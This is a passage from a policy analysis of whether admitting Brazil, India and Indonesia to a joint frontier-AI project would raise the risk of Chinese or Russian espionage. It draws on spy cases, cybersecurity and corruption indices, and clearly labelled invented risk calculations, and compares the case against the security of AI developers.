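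Such a small concession is weak evidence that Brazil would trade away an ally's secrets. The United States made a much larger one in 2022, when it exchanged the arms dealer Viktor Bout, who was serving 25 years, for the basketball player Brittney Griner. But the Brazilian case shows that Brasília and Washington may disagree about what to do with a captured spy. The founders would need to settle that before Brazilian staff handled secrets.

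China's leverage is mostly economic. It is Brazil's largest export customer and Indonesia's largest trading partner, so it could threaten to buy less Brazilian soy or Indonesian nickel. Such threats do not always work. China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and other goods in 2020, but Australia kept its ban on Huawei's 5G equipment and joined a submarine partnership with the United States and Britain in 2021. A government also cannot hand over model weights it has no access to, though Brazil could still change its vote to protect its soybean trade.

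### Disclosure of plans and votes

Even board members who never saw the code might learn when the project would finish its next model, how much computing power it planned to buy, which security weaknesses it had put off fixing, or how each state intended to vote. China could use this information to time its own work or to lobby undecided members.

Hungary is the best documented case. *Kremlin Hotline* (Cieśla, Gielewska and colleagues, 2026) published transcripts of calls between the Hungarian foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, and Russian officials from 2023 to 2025. In August 2024, Szijjártó told Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, about an argument at the previous day's closed meeting of EU foreign ministers. Lithuania's foreign minister at the time, who had been in the argument, confirmed that it took place. In June 2025, Szijjártó told Russia's deputy energy minister that he had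 removed 72 entities from a draft EU sanctions list, and asked for help finding arguments to remove more.

Szijjártó acknowledged speaking to Lavrov before and after EU meetings but defended the calls as normal diplomacy. According to Dell'Omodarme (2026), in *The Hungarian minister confirms*, he also claimed that ministers never discuss secret matters at these meetings and that all the others bring their phones into the room. Even if that is true, Russia learned who had argued for what. Most of what a board discusses would likewise be too sensitive to share with a rival but not secret enough to be classified.

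Other EU governments partly solved this problem by limiting the confidential material that Hungary received and holding sensitive talks in smaller groups, as Euromaidan Press' *EU sidelines Hungary in closed-door meetings as diplomats cite suspected Kremlin back-channel* (2026) describes. The transcripts suggest that withholding documents can work. Szijjártó complained that the EU would not show Hungary its papers on the oil trader 2Rivers, which the EU later sanctioned. But the excluded state still votes on matters that the others no longer discuss openly in front of it. If the founders of a joint project treated India that way, they might lose much of the legitimacy they gained by admitting it.

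### Is membership a cause of leaks or a sign of other ties?

A candidate could reduce the danger of leaks by leaving BRICS or the SCO if membership itself caused them. But if membership is only a sign of ties that exist anyway, leaving would change little, and the founders should look at those ties directly. Arms imports are one tie that outsiders can measure. The last column of the table gives Russia's or China's share of a state's arms imports in the SIPRI data for 2021–25, where either country is among the state's three largest suppliers.

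| State | Full membership | Largest supplier | Russian or Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | BRICS and SCO | Russia | Russia 40% |
| Kazakhstan | SCO | Russia | Russia 83% |
| Brazil | BRICS | France | None in top three |
| Indonesia | BRICS | Italy | None in top three |
| United Arab Emirates | BRICS | United States | None in top three |
| Egypt | BRICS | France | None in top three |
| Algeria | Neither | Russia | Russia 39%, China 27% |
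| Serbia | Neither | China | China 61%, Russia 7% |

BRICS membership is a poor guide to where these states buy weapons. Four of the five BRICS members in the table buy mostly from the West, while Algeria and Serbia, which belong to neither BRICS nor the SCO, buy heavily from Russia or China. SCO membership fits arms ties better, though the table has only two SCO members. BRICS membership is also a poor guide to the spying cases, which involve Hungary and Estonia, both NATO members. Russia also gave two officers Argentine identities for work in Slovenia, and Argentina is not in BRICS.

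An example with invented numbers shows how much an analyst should infer from membership. In it, half of 2,000 states belong to a grouping with China and Russia. A state has close ties if its arms purchases, equipment and record of spying cases all indicate a deep relationship with either power, and loose ties otherwise. Close ties are more common among members, and states with close ties leak more often. Membership itself also adds slightly to the risk because it involves extra meetings.

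| Invented figures | 1,000 members | 1,000 non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Close ties | 600 states, 126 leak (21%) | 200 states, 40 leak (20%) |
| Loose ties | 400 states, 22 leak (5.5%) | 800 states, 40 leak (5%) |
| All | 148 leak (14.8%) | 80 leak (8%) |

Before learning anything about a particular state, the analyst should put the chance of close ties at 40% (800 of 2,000) and the chance of a leak at 11.4% (228 of 2,000). Then the analyst learns that the state is a member. Three-quarters of the states with close ties are members, but only a third of those with loose ties. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance of close ties:

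(0.75 × 0.40) ÷ (0.75 × 0.40 + 0.333 × 0.60) = 0.60

For a member, the estimated chance of a leak rises to 14.8%, nearly twice the figure for a non-member. The analyst then examines the state's arms, equipment and spying records. If they show close ties, the estimate is 21% for a member and 20% for a non-member. If they show loose ties, it is 5.5% for a member and 5% for a non-member. Membership is useful evidence as a substitute for the records, but it adds almost nothing once the analyst has read them.

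This result assumes that membership does little harm by itself, which nobody has measured. The assumption seems reasonable for Russian officers with false papers and for Chinese routers, since both can operate in a country that belongs to neither BRICS nor the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. It is less reliable for the disclosure of plans and votes. BRICS leaders have pledged to seek a common position on AI governance, so a Brazilian diplomat preparing for a BRICS meeting would have an official reason to discuss the project's plans.

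Membership could also create ties over time, since a BRICS research programme might lead to friendships, joint laboratories and equipment purchases that are later recorded as bilateral. Comparing states with the same ties would then understate the effect of membership. The records of spying are also incomplete, because they include only spies who were caught. For both reasons membership should keep some weight, especially in a forecast of where a state will stand in ten years, but the bilateral record is a much better guide to which states to trust with secrets next year.

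### How long an alignment lasts

BRICS membership can change with one election. In August 2023 the group invited Argentina to join the following January. Javier Milei became president on 10 December and declined the invitation later that month. Argentina has since ordered combat aircraft from Denmark, but Milei's government kept a currency swap with China's central bank because it needed the money. An analyst who relied on BRICS membership would have concluded that Argentina had changed sides completely, although its financial tie to China had hardly changed.

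Brazil will very probably stay active in BRICS and keep its distance from Washington until at least the start of 2031, because Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won the runoff in its October 2026 presidential election. He took 51.79% of valid votes against Flávio Bolsonaro's 48.21%, according to People's Daily's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). His new four-year term begins on 5 January 2027. The result "cements Brazil as a counterweight to Washington", according to an Associated Press report published by PBS News, *Lula bucks regional shift to the right* (2026). Donald Trump said the vote looked "rigged", according to Chatham House's *Lula wins Brazil’s presidential election; Trump says vote looks ‘rigged’* (2026).

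A swing of less than two percentage points would have elected Bolsonaro, whom Trump would have welcomed as an ally. Brazil might still have stayed in BRICS. Bolsonaro's father, Jair, was close to Trump while president of Brazil from 2019 to 2022, yet he hosted a BRICS summit and visited Vladimir Putin in Moscow days before Russia invaded Ukraine. Brazil's trade with China and its need for Russian fertiliser continue from one president to the next.

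A joint project might run for a decade or more, through several elections in every member state. If a member's government moved closer to Beijing, the founders could stop sending it documents, but its engineers would still know the training methods they had already learned. The founders should therefore judge a candidate more by the governments it might plausibly elect while the project's secrets remain valuable than by the one in office when it applies.

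### India's reasons to guard against China

India's rivalry with China could give it a stronger motive to guard the project's models than some of the founders have. Indian and Chinese troops fought on their disputed border in 2020, and at least twenty Indian soldiers died. George and colleagues attribute India's arms imports to its tensions with both China and Pakistan, and China supplied 80% of Pakistan's imported arms in 2021–25. If China stole a frontier model from a site near Mumbai, its army could use the model against India and might share the benefits with Pakistan, so an Indian government would need little American pressure to take the threat seriously.

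However, an engineer in debt may not share the state's motive, and even a strong motive does not guarantee competent security. The motive is also weaker against Russia, which India regards as an old partner. In October 2025 Hindustan Aeronautics signed an agreement with Russia's United Aircraft Corporation to make passenger jets, according to Bloomberg's *India, Russia Sign Jet Manufacturing Pact Before Putin’s Visit* (2025). An Indian official who found a Russian intelligence officer near the project would have to consider whether a public arrest would threaten the supply of spare parts for much of the air force.

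Russia, whose war economy depends heavily on China, might also give China what it stole in exchange for chips or money. India could then lose the weights to China through Russia even if it watched Chinese visitors closely. Before giving Indian staff full access, the founders would need to know how India handles Russian intelligence officers, and they can learn little about that from its hostility to China.

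## How strong the candidates' counterintelligence and information security are

The claim that Brazil, India and Indonesia protect secrets poorly is well supported for Indonesia's government networks but less so for the rest. There is little public evidence on how these states vet staff and catch spies. Several proposed founders also have security weaknesses, and on some measures Japan looks closer to India than to Britain.

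"Weak security" can refer to four separate capacities:

- **Network defence:** keeping hackers out of computer systems, and noticing quickly when they get in.
- **Vetting and handling of secrets:** deciding who may see classified material, and controlling where it goes.
- **Catching spies:** finding foreign officers and the people they have recruited.
- **Independence from domestic politics:** whether the security services work on threats to the state or on the government's opponents.

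The founders of a joint project could supply some of these protections themselves. At a data centre near Mumbai, for example, they could install their own network and monitor it from abroad. But they would depend on the Intelligence Bureau, India's domestic intelligence agency, to follow a Russian diplomat around Delhi, because they could not send American officers to do it. Belfield expects that companies aiming for SL4 or SL5 may need help from their own state's security agencies. A site in India would probably also need help from Indian agencies.

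### What the indices count

The *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024*, published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, puts all three candidates in its top tier. Governments answer 82 scored questions on laws, technical bodies, strategy, training and cooperation, and ITU staff check the evidence. A country earns points for having a national incident response team, whether or not that team could detect a Chinese intrusion. ITU notes that the index does not measure the quality or impact of what countries do. The top tier has 46 countries, including Tanzania and Bangladesh. Canada is in the second tier with China and Russia, and New Zealand is in the third with Libya and Myanmar.

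The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, relied more on expert judgement. In 2021 it assessed fifteen countries in seven categories. OODA Loop's *Don't Rely on Tiered Rankings to Measure Cyber Power* lists the categories, which include strategy, intelligence, security and the ability to attack others. NDTV reported that India and Indonesia came in the third and lowest tier, but so did Japan. OODA Loop points out that the researchers worked mostly from public information, which is a serious limit on a subject that governments keep secret.

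The Harvard Belfer Center's *National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022) is broader still, ranking thirty countries on how well they use cyber means to reach national goals. Those goals include collecting foreign intelligence and controlling information as well as defence, according to MeriTalk's *US Ranks Number 1 in New Cyber Power Report*. Brazil came last overall, last in surveillance and 28th in intelligence, according to SecureWorld. A country that seldom spies on others or monitors its own citizens will score badly on such an index even if its networks are sound. But Brazil ranked in the bottom third in every category, so its defences did not rank well either.

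The closest measure of the human side of security is Transparency International's Government Defence Integrity Index (GDI), in which researchers rate the safeguards against corruption in a country's defence sector from 0 to 100. These safeguards matter here because an official who can award a contract for a bribe can probably also sell a secret document. The *GDI Methods Paper* (2020) stresses that the index does not measure corruption itself. The *GDI 2020 Global Report* (2021) gives Brazil the same score as South Korea, a proposed founder, and a higher score than Canada.

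| State | ITU 2024 | IISS 2021 | GDI 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Tier 1 | Not covered | 59 |
| India | Tier 1 | Third tier | 50 |
| Indonesia | Tier 1 | Third tier | 47 |
| United Kingdom | Tier 1 | Second tier | 76 |
| Japan | Tier 1 | Third tier | 60 |
| Canada | Tier 2 | Second tier | 54 |

The defence scores date from 2020 and are probably still the latest for the states in the table. Transparency International is releasing the next edition in stages, and the first stage covered seventeen countries in sub-Saharan Africa (Clamadieu, Ofori-Mensah and colleagues, 2026, *High stakes and weak safeguards*).

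None of the four indices measures whether a state could stop a determined foreign intelligence service. They are most useful as a warning against treating the candidates as one group and the founders as another.

### Network defence

Indonesia has the worst public record of the three. In June 2024 a criminal gang encrypted the files in a temporary national data centre in Surabaya and demanded $8 million. The attack disrupted more than 200 public bodies and slowed immigration checks at airports. Officials said 98% of the data in one compromised facility had no backup. The communications ministry and the national cyber agency both blamed the agencies that stored their data there, according to Stratsea. The gang later released a decryption key for free. A site that such a gang could shut down would not meet SL3, let alone SL4 or SL5.

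In September 2021 the security company Recorded Future reported that hackers it linked to China had entered the networks of at least ten Indonesian ministries and agencies, including the State Intelligence Agency (BIN). BIN denied that its servers were compromised. If Recorded Future was right, suspected Chinese hackers had entered the networks of the agency that would have to protect Indonesian project staff from recruitment by Chinese intelligence.

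Indonesia's institutions have been slow to catch up. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia's cybersecurity needs more than a law* (2026) reports that the country's cybersecurity bill was still before parliament in June 2026, eight years after Singapore passed such a law. Indonesia has no unified authority to take charge in a major incident, according to the Lowy Institute's *Indonesia's cyber coordinator*. ASPI, an Australian think tank, reports that many attacks go uninvestigated because the police lack people and money. Indonesia came last in a 2023 ranking of cyber defence in the world's twenty largest economies, The Straits Times (2024) reported. This is compatible with Indonesia's place in the ITU's top tier, because a government can create all the right offices and still run them badly.

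India's defences are uneven. In 2019, malware that researchers tied to North Korea infected the administrative network of the Kudankulam nuclear power plant. The operator said the plant's control systems, which ran on a separate network, were unaffected. IISS's *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* records that India first denied the attack and then played it down. Partners in a joint project would worry more about that response than about the infection, because they would need to hear about a breach within hours.

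Indian agencies also communicate slowly with each other. From early 2020, Chinese hackers targeted the power sector in Maharashtra, the state that contains Mumbai. According to IISS, the national computer emergency response team told the state police in November 2020, but the centre responsible for critical infrastructure did not alert the power ministry until February 2021. Nachiappan and Rajeev (2021), in *India as a Muddling Cyber-Power*, highlight IISS's findings that this fragmentation is India's weakness and that its vigilant private sector is a strength. IISS found Indian finance better protected than the rest of the economy because the central bank sets strict rules and audits compliance. A privately run data centre under a similarly demanding regulator could therefore be much safer than a typical Indian ministry.

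Brazil falls between the two. Its cyber defences are among the best in Latin America but less sophisticated than those of many Western states, according to Carnegie Endowment (2023). In November 2020 ransomware locked the files of the Superior Court of Justice, one of the country's highest courts, and halted its work for several days. Brazil adopted its first national cybersecurity policy only in 2023, a year after federal auditors had listed information security among the public administration's high-risk weaknesses. One reason, IISS suggests in its second volume, is that Brazil faces few external threats and so has put the digital economy ahead of cyber-intelligence, according to the summary in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *IISS the impact of cyber ops in the war against Ukraine*. That reason would no longer apply if Brazil received something China badly wanted.

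Leading state attackers have also breached the founders' networks. In 2015 the United States disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Those files list the debts, relatives and foreign contacts of people with security clearances, the information most useful for recruiting them as spies. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Chinese military hackers had penetrated Japan's classified defence networks, and that the American National Security Agency had discovered them in 2020. The security gap between candidates and founders is clearest against criminals and ordinary intrusions. It may be much narrower against a top-priority Chinese operation, because few government networks anywhere are built to resist one.

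### Vetting and the handling of secrets

A vetting system has to decide whom to trust, keep checking them afterwards, and limit what each person can carry away. Transparency International assesses a small part of this, namely whether intelligence services choose their senior staff by objective criteria and investigate their past conduct. India scores 25 out of 100 (*India GDI 2020 Scorecard*, 2021), the same as Japan (*Japan GDI 2020 Scorecard*, 2021). Canada scores 33 (*Canada GDI 2020 Scorecard*, 2021) and Britain 92 (*United Kingdom GDI 2020 Scorecard*, 2021). These scores cover senior intelligence officials, so they are weak evidence about how any of these countries would vet an AI engineer.

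India has guarded nuclear and missile secrets for decades, and some have leaked. In 2021 a court in Odisha sentenced Ishwar Behera, a contract cameraman at a missile test range, to life imprisonment for passing information to a Pakistani agent. In June 2024 a court in Nagpur gave the same sentence to Nishant Agarwal, an engineer at BrahMos Aerospace, which makes cruise missiles with Russia. In December 2025 the Bombay High Court overturned Agarwal's spying convictions and upheld only a lesser one, for carelessly handling secret files that investigators had found on his personal computer.

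After the appeal, the Agarwal case is no longer good evidence that Pakistan recruited an Indian engineer, but it still suggests that an engineer could take missile files home without anyone stopping him. A joint project could prevent that with its own equipment, such as machines that cannot copy files to outside devices. A case like Behera's is harder to prevent because a contractor who attends the tests can describe them from memory.

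In Brazil in July 2025, thieves took more than 500 million reais (roughly $100 million) through C&M Software, a company that connects smaller banks to the central bank's payment system. Police arrested an employee who, they said, had sold his login for 5,000 reais and then helped the thieves further for another 10,000, less than $3,000 in total. C&M was a private firm and its staff held no state secrets, so the case reveals little about Brazil's official clearances. But it does show how cheaply an outsider can buy access through a contractor, which is a risk for data centres because they use many contractors.

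Broader corruption figures show the same pattern. In Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026), where a higher score means a cleaner public sector, the United States scores 64, Britain 70 and Canada 75. Transparency International's summary for Asia and the Pacific lists India at 39 and Indonesia at 34, and The Brazilian Report's *Corruption perception, inflation, biodiesel* lists Brazil at 35. These gaps are much wider than those in the defence index, perhaps because the defence index gives credit for written safeguards, while the perceptions index reflects how experts and business people see the public sector. The perceptions index is probably more relevant to the risk of a foreign officer bribing an official.

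The founders' own failures show how much a project would depend on vetting. Klaus Fuchs had been passing secrets to Moscow since 1941 when he joined the Manhattan Project with the British mission in December 1943. MI5, the British security service, had reports of his communist past and judged the risk acceptable. American officials accepted Britain's assurance that he was cleared and did not investigate him themselves. A joint project whose members recognised one another's clearances would repeat that arrangement, which failed in 1943 even though the clearance came from the United States' closest ally.

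Jack Teixeira, a junior airman who maintained computer systems at an intelligence unit in Massachusetts, had passed an American security check, and his job gave him access to top-secret material. From 2022 he shared hundreds of pages of it with friends in an online chat group. Supervisors had noticed him looking at intelligence he did not need and warned him, but left his access in place. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, after the documents had spread across the internet, and a court sentenced him to fifteen years in prison in November 2024. He wanted to impress people he played games with, so a search for foreign contacts would not have stopped him.

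Some founders built their clearance systems only recently. Japan's system for vetting people who handle sensitive economic and technological information, including staff of private companies, took effect in May 2025. The United States signed agreements with India in 2002 and Brazil in 2010 on protecting shared military secrets. American officials therefore thought the two countries' rules good enough for some classified material, but the agreements covered nothing as valuable as a frontier model.

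### Catching spies, and why known cases mislead

It is tempting to compare states by counting the spies they have exposed. The count depends on three things at once:

known cases = spies at work × share caught × share of those cases made public

The number of publicly known spy cases can be a misleading measure of a country's counterintelligence, because it rises when a good service catches more spies and falls when a secretive government publishes less.

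| Invented figures | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Spies at work | 20 | 50 |
| Caught | 10 (50%) | 5 (10%) |
| Made public | 8 (80% of those caught) | 2 (40% of those caught) |
| Never caught | 10 | 45 |

State B has more than four times as many spies still at work as State A, although a newspaper reader would think State A had four times as many spies.

Espionage can stay hidden for decades. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, gave the Soviet Union secrets from Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed the bomb. American codebreakers identified him around 1950 from Soviet messages, but prosecutors could not use the messages in court without revealing that the Americans had decoded them. The public learned of the case only in the mid-1990s. A count of espionage convictions in 1960 would have omitted one of the most damaging spies in the project.

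Size distorts the comparison as well. Roughly four million Americans hold security clearances, so the United States would produce more leakers than Indonesia even if each cleared American were more trustworthy. It also has more secrets that China and Russia want. A fair comparison would use leaks per cleared person and adjust for how hard foreign intelligence services were trying, but there is no public data for that.

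A country's counterintelligence is better judged by how long a spy worked, who noticed first, and what the service did next than by the number of cases. Fuchs spied for about eight years before intercepted Soviet messages exposed him in 1949, long after the vetting had failed. Brazil was slow to notice the Russian officer Sergey Cherkasov and needed a CIA tip to catch him, but its police followed up very well and identified at least eight more. Cherkasov's conviction was for false documents, so a count of espionage convictions would not reflect any of this work.

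Most of India's known espionage cases involve Pakistan. After a short conflict between the two countries in May 2025, Indian authorities arrested about a dozen people, including a paramilitary policeman, on suspicion of spying for Pakistan. Arrests probably rose because the authorities were searching harder, since the suspects are unlikely to have all started spying that month. IISS likewise says that terrorism, internal violence and the conflict over Kashmir shape India's intelligence priorities. The Intelligence Bureau handles both counter-terrorism and counterintelligence, so tracking militants may take officers away from watching Chinese visitors.

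India's best-known counterintelligence failure involved a friendly power, the United States. In 2004, Rabinder Singh, a senior officer in India's foreign intelligence service, came under suspicion of working for the CIA. Colleagues watched him for months, but he escaped through Nepal to the United States. Weak recruitment may contribute to such failures. According to ORF's *India's Enduring Challenge of Intelligence Reforms* (2020), a plan to recruit openly and build a dedicated intelligence career failed, leaving police officers dominant in the agencies. Neither the Singh case nor the recruitment problem shows how India would deal with a Russian intelligence officer.

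There is very little public evidence about the quality of Indonesia's counterintelligence. In 1982 Indonesia caught a naval officer selling survey data to Soviet officials, and few comparable cases have become public since. This scarcity is not evidence of weakness, because an excellent service that kept its cases secret would leave the same record. However, Indonesia's military, police and civilian intelligence services compete with one another and look mainly for domestic threats, which gives some reason to expect weak counterintelligence against foreign states.

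A case in South Korea shows how seriously China can penetrate a founding state's intelligence service. In January 2025 a military court sentenced a civilian employee of the country's Defence Intelligence Command to twenty years for selling secrets, including details of undercover agents, to a contact believed to work for Chinese intelligence, whom he had begun helping in 2017. South Korea eventually caught him and published the case, so it now looks worse than Indonesia on a simple count of published cases.

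### Independence from domestic politics

A security service that a president uses against opponents has less time to look for foreign spies. It may also suppress findings that would embarrass the president, and it can lose experienced staff in a purge after a change of government. Suppressed findings are probably the greatest danger to a joint project, because the other members would keep trusting someone the host already suspected.

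Brazil has the best-documented abuse of the three. According to the Federal Police, officials of the Brazilian Intelligence Agency (Abin) used Israeli-made software during Jair Bolsonaro's presidency to track the phones of judges, politicians and journalists without legal authority. In June 2025 the police formally accused more than thirty people, including Abin's former director, Alexandre Ramagem. They also accused the agency's head under Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of obstructing the investigation. Cepik (2021) described concern about the politicisation of law enforcement and security under Bolsonaro, and noted that congressional oversight had developed slowly and covered little beyond Abin.

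Outsiders know so much about Abin because another Brazilian institution investigated it. Investigating the intelligence services has been harder in India. In 2021 a group of news organisations reported that the phone numbers of opposition politicians and journalists were on a list of possible targets for Pegasus, spyware that its Israeli maker sells only to governments. The Indian government denied unlawful surveillance. A committee appointed by the Supreme Court found malware on five of the 29 phones it examined but could not establish that it was Pegasus, and the chief justice said the government had not cooperated. Transparency International gives India 0 out of 100 for oversight of its intelligence services. No founding statute sets out the Intelligence Bureau's powers.

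Indonesia's president took direct control of BIN, the state intelligence agency, in 2020. Transparency International's *Indonesia GDI 2020 Brief* (2021) warned that the military was becoming more politicised as it took on more internal security work. Transparency International rated the corruption risk in Indonesia's military operations as critical, with a score of 16 out of 100. In March 2025 parliament allowed serving officers to hold posts in more civilian bodies. These facts show a drift towards military influence but do not prove that BIN has spied on the government's rivals.

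Japan and South Korea, two of the proposed founders, would also fail a strict test of independence. Japan scores 13 for oversight of its intelligence services, against 75 for Britain and 88 for Canada. South Korea's intelligence service posted political messages online to help the governing party's candidate in the 2012 presidential election, and in December 2024 the country's military counterintelligence command took part in President Yoon Suk Yeol's brief imposition of martial law. South Korea's courts sent the intelligence service's former director to prison for the 2012 abuse, much as Brazil's police pursued Abin. If the founders accept South Korea because it corrects its own abuses, they would have to give Brazil some credit for the same reason.

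### What the evidence supports for each state

The table gives a judgement for each capacity and the level of confidence that public evidence allows. "Typical founder" means a state such as Canada, Germany or Japan, rather than the United States or Britain.

| Capacity | Brazil | India | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network defence | Weaker than a typical founder (moderate confidence) | Government weaker, finance much better (moderate) | Clearly weaker (high) |
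| Vetting and handling of secrets | Rules exist, but bribery is a concern (low) | Long experience and some serious lapses (low to moderate) | Probably weaker (low) |
| Catching spies | Slow to notice Russian officers, strong once alerted (moderate) | Active against Pakistan, unknown against Russia and largely so against China (low) | Services look inward; almost no public record (very low) |
| Independence from domestic politics | Serious abuse, which other institutions pursued (high) | Weak oversight (moderate to high) | Growing military influence (moderate) |

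Confidence is highest about the candidates' network defence, where the founders depend on them least. The founders could compensate for Indonesia's poor network defence by building and guarding the project's systems themselves. A weak Indian response to Russian intelligence officers would be harder to compensate for, and public sources barely cover how India responds to them.

The founders could learn more about a candidate's security by testing it before they handed over anything valuable. They could hire a team of hackers to attack a proposed site, with the host's consent, and see how long the local staff took to notice. They could ask Brazil to let them re-examine a random sample of its security clearances. They could pass India's Intelligence Bureau a genuine lead on a Russian officer and see what the bureau did with it. A candidate might find such tests insulting, particularly if Japan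 and South Korea did not have to take them.

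## How much risk an added member brings

On plausible but invented figures, three new members would add about eight percentage points to a joint project's yearly risk of theft if they had full access, and less than half a point if their access were limited. Nobody has measured the real risks, so the calculation is useful mainly for finding which inputs matter most. One of these is the security of the developer that trains the model, and today's leading developers are probably not secure enough to stop a determined state.

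### From one member's risk to the project's

Each member has some chance, p, of causing a loss in a given year. A loss here means that China or Russia obtains the weights or an important research secret through that member. The project has a safe year only if every member does. If the risks are independent, so that a loss through one member makes a loss through another neither more nor less likely, the chance of a safe year is every member's chance of avoiding a loss, multiplied together. Subtracting that product from 1 gives the chance of at least one loss:

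project's chance = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The developer needs a term of its own because it holds the weights whoever else belongs to the project. In this invented example, the developer has a 20% chance of a loss each year and each of the nine founders has a 1% chance:

1 − 0.80 × 0.99⁹ = 1 − 0.7308 = 26.9%

Brazil, India and Indonesia then join with full access. Each has a 4% chance, four times a founder's, because its vetting is weaker or its ties to China and Russia are closer:

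1 − 0.7308 × 0.96³ = 35.3%

If they join with limited access instead, each might have a 0.2% chance:

1 − 0.7308 × 0.998³ = 27.4%

Admitting the three states with full access adds 8.4 percentage points to the risk, while admitting them with limited access adds 0.4. Their BRICS ties are the same in both cases, so access matters more than membership. The size of the gap follows from the assumption that limited access cuts each newcomer's risk to a twentieth. That assumption is reasonable for model weights, since a state can't lose weights it doesn't hold. It is weaker for research secrets, which board members might learn from briefings.

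### Changing the inputs

The table repeats the calculation with different invented inputs, changing one thing at a time.

| What changes | Founders only | Three join with full access | Three join with limited access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the example above) | 26.9% | 35.3% | 27.4% |
| Developer's chance is 5% | 13.2% | 23.2% | 13.7% |
| Developer's chance is 50% | 54.3% | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| Newcomers with full access are as safe as founders (1%) | 26.9% | 29.1% | 27.4% |
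| Newcomers with full access are much worse (10%) | 26.9% | 46.7% | 27.4% |
| Limited access leaks ten times as much (2%) | 26.9% | 35.3% | 31.2% |
| Every chance doubles | 50.0% | 61.0% | 50.6% |

Cutting the developer's risk from 20% to 5% lowers the total risk by more than admitting the three full-access members raises it. The total is 23.2% with a well-protected developer and all three new members, compared with 26.9% with a poorly protected developer and only the founders. If the founders cited security as a reason to exclude India but left the developer's defences unchanged, they would be neglecting the larger risk.

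A new member adds less risk to a project that is already insecure. The increase equals the newcomer's own chance of losing something in a given year multiplied by the chance that the project would otherwise have lost nothing. At a developer risk of 50%, the three newcomers add only 5.3 percentage points, because in many of the years when they lose something, the developer does too. The small increase is a poor argument for admitting them, since the founders would presumably want to fix the developer's security, and the newcomers would then add more risk.

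Limited access would still add risk if board papers and technical briefings turned out to reveal a good deal. In that case, shown in the row for leaky limited access, the three would add 4.3 points, about half as much as with full access.

The yearly risk of a loss also builds up over time. With the original inputs, the project with only its founders has a 79% chance of at least one loss within five years. Limited access for the three newcomers raises this to 80%, and full access to 89%.

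### Where the formula breaks

Independence is the weakest assumption because one attacker may pursue several members at once. China's intelligence services might give the project little attention in most years and then make it a top priority. Imagine that this happens in one year out of five, and that every member's risk rises sharply in that year while its long-run average stays the same:

| Invented figures | Ordinary year | Priority year | Average |
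|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Each founder | 0.5% | 3% | 1% |
| Each newcomer with full access | 1% | 16% | 4% |
| Project with founders only | 14.0% | 69.6% | 25.1% |
| Project with all three newcomers | 16.5% | 82.0% | 29.6% |

The newcomers now add 4.5 points on average, compared with 8.4 if losses are assumed to be independent. They mostly lose the weights in years when the developer would probably have lost them anyway.

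The formula can also understate the risk if an attacker adapts. An intelligence service that fails against the developer may turn to whichever member looks easiest, so a newcomer's risk would be highest in the years when attacks on everyone else had failed. In that case the three could add at most 12 points, the sum of their individual chances. The attacker might also put more effort into India once Indian staff had something worth stealing, which would make the 4% estimate too low.

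A member's risk also depends on how many of its people have access. If each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, a state with two such people has a 0.2% chance of a leak and a state with forty has a 3.9% chance, close to the figures used above for limited and full access. With 400 people the chance is 33%, whether the state is Canada or India. By this reasoning, thirty Indian engineers with full access would be a smaller risk than several hundred from a founding state, unless the Indians were many times more likely to leak. The founders should therefore track the number of people with access as closely as the number of member states.

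The risks to weights and research secrets should also be calculated differently. Once China has a copy of the weights, a second theft of the same file does the project almost no further harm, so the relevant figure is the chance of at least one theft. Research secrets leak piece by piece. One engineer might reveal how the project prepares its data and another how it connects its chips, and the rival gains from both. The expected number of leaks is therefore a better measure for research secrets, and each new member adds its own expected leaks in full.

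Theft of know-how is also harder to slow than theft of model weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a scheme meant to lengthen the time needed to copy weights covertly from minutes or hours to days or years, but no comparable scheme can slow engineers who share what they know in conversation.

### How secure the developers are now

The 20% chance assigned to the developer is a guess, and public evidence does not narrow it much. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. If that record covered five leading developers for three years each, it would amount to fifteen developer-years without a known theft. At a 20% yearly risk per developer, the chance of such a record would be 3.5% if every theft became public, but 74% if only one in ten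 did. The lack of known thefts is therefore compatible with a high risk if most thefts stay hidden, which is plausible because copying the weights leaves the original file in place.

Developers' security has probably improved since Belfield judged in 2024 that no company met SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on AI companies' internal models, puts leading developers at roughly SL3. This is an outsider's estimate, not an audit, and SL3 is still two levels below the level needed to stop a top-priority state operation. The commentary also describes an April 2026 breach at the American developer Anthropic, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the company's Mythos Preview model. Gaining use of a model is less serious than copying its weights, but a breach through a contractor would be a concern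 for any joint project.

The companies' own commitments mostly don't promise security that would stop states. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which covers criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". Anthropic leaves protection against theft by state-level adversaries to a higher standard that it expects to need later. Google DeepMind recommends security levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do, and reserves SL4 roughly for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement. The critical commentary *AI companies aren't planning to secure* objects that DeepMind only recommends these levels and gives no details that would make its plans credible.

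Companies may be unable to close this gap alone. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than twenty experts and concluded that AI developers face threats from states that no single company can handle. Several of the researchers work for firms that sell AI security services, a disclosed conflict of interest, but they are not alone in this view. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of governing developers' security for RAND. They rated self-regulation lowest for security and government-enforced standards highest. They expected government standards to have the best chance of defending against states, but also to cost the industry most.

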